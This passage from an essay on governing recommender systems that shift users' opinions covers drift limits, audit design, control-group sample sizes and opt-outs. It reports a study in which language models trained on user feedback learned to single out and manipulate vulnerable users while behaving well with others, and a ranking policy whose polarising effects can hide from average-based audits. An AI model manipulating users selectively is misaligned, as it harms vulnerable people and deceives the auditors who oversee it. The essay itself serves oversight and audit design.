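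The strongest objection to this caution is that engagement ranking already steers opinions in a direction nobody voted for. Gauthier and colleagues' results support this, as does *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025). This audit of posts by 436 German politicians found that X's default feed showed more content from the far-right AfD than from any other party. Some of the excess attention to parties at both extremes seems to come from engagement, and some from unknown factors related to party.

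The objection shows that a platform should also have to justify keeping its current ranker, but not that any particular replacement is legitimate. A policy that targets opinions directly may also move them further than a ranker that changes them by accident. However, a platform can publish a deliberate target, and outsiders can check whether the policy pursues it.

### Limits on drift

A limit on drift in mean stance would keep the average opinion within some distance of where it would have been without the policy. This would catch a one-sided shift like PolicySim's but miss the tampering that Kasirzadeh and Evans describe. Their policy makes left-wing users more left-wing and right-wing users more right-wing, so the two shifts can cancel out in the average. The limit would also allow a policy to move everyone from ±0.6 to zero.

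A limit on each person's drift from baseline, like the penalty in Mariano and Frasca's controllers, would catch both. But it would also restrict people who reached a new view after a good argument. One compromise is a strict limit on the mean and a looser one on individuals, with human review of any group that moves unusually far. The limits could exclude dislike of the other side, so the policy could still reduce it.

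Applying either limit requires a control group, because news and elections also change opinions. If stance scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, a platform would need about 1,570 users in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in the mean. A large platform can easily meet this requirement, but the comparison assumes that the stance classifier errs equally in both groups. Treated users will also influence friends in the control group, which makes the measured drift too small. Assigning whole communities to the same group would reduce this problem.

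Averages can also hide harm to a few people. If the opinions of 2% of users moved by 0.5 and the rest stayed the same, the mean would change by only 0.01. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A recommender is a different system, but Kasirzadeh and Evans's policy also profiled users before deciding how to treat them.

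### Audits

Outside auditors usually create accounts and record what the platform shows them. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes an audit in which each account browsed both of X's feeds. Differences between accounts therefore don't affect the comparison of the two feeds, but activity in one feed may affect the other.

Results can vary with place and time, so a single audit can give the wrong impression of a feed's usual effect. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), an audit around the 2022 US midterms, found that Twitter's ranked feed moved politically neutral accounts only slightly to the right, and their sources remained in the least biased category on average. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated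 switching from a ranked to a chronological feed month by month, and engagement rose in about a third of the months.

An auditor who counted cross-viewpoint exposure could mistake tampering for an improvement. In the second quarter of Kasirzadeh and Evans's sessions, the policy mainly shows users posts from the other side, so it would get an excellent score for that period. Auditors would need to follow the order of posts over time and ask consenting real users whether their opinions changed. They would also need access to the reward and a record of every change to it, since a small change to the target can reverse the system's purpose.

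### Opt-outs

Opting out appears effective in models of user behaviour. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), a user who always clicks settles at a weighted average of their original opinion and the opinion in the feed. If the original opinion is −1, the feed shows +1 and the original has a weight of 0.6, the user ends up at −0.2. A user who gradually uses the platform less returns to −1. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) extends the idea to users in a social network and cites surveys in which people say they adjust what they consume in response to recommendations.

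The models assume that a person's original opinion persists and regains its influence once exposure falls. The experiment on X gives less reason for confidence in this, because turning the ranked feed on changed opinions but turning it off had no comparable effect. Real users may have adopted the new opinion as their own, or the accounts they follow may still expose them to the same influence.

An opt-out would therefore work better if it also listed the accounts a user had followed through recommendations and offered to remove them. Friends who keep the learned feed could still pass on its influence to users who opt out. Users can opt out only if they know that the policy is trained to change something, so the platform would have to tell them what the policy is rewarded for.
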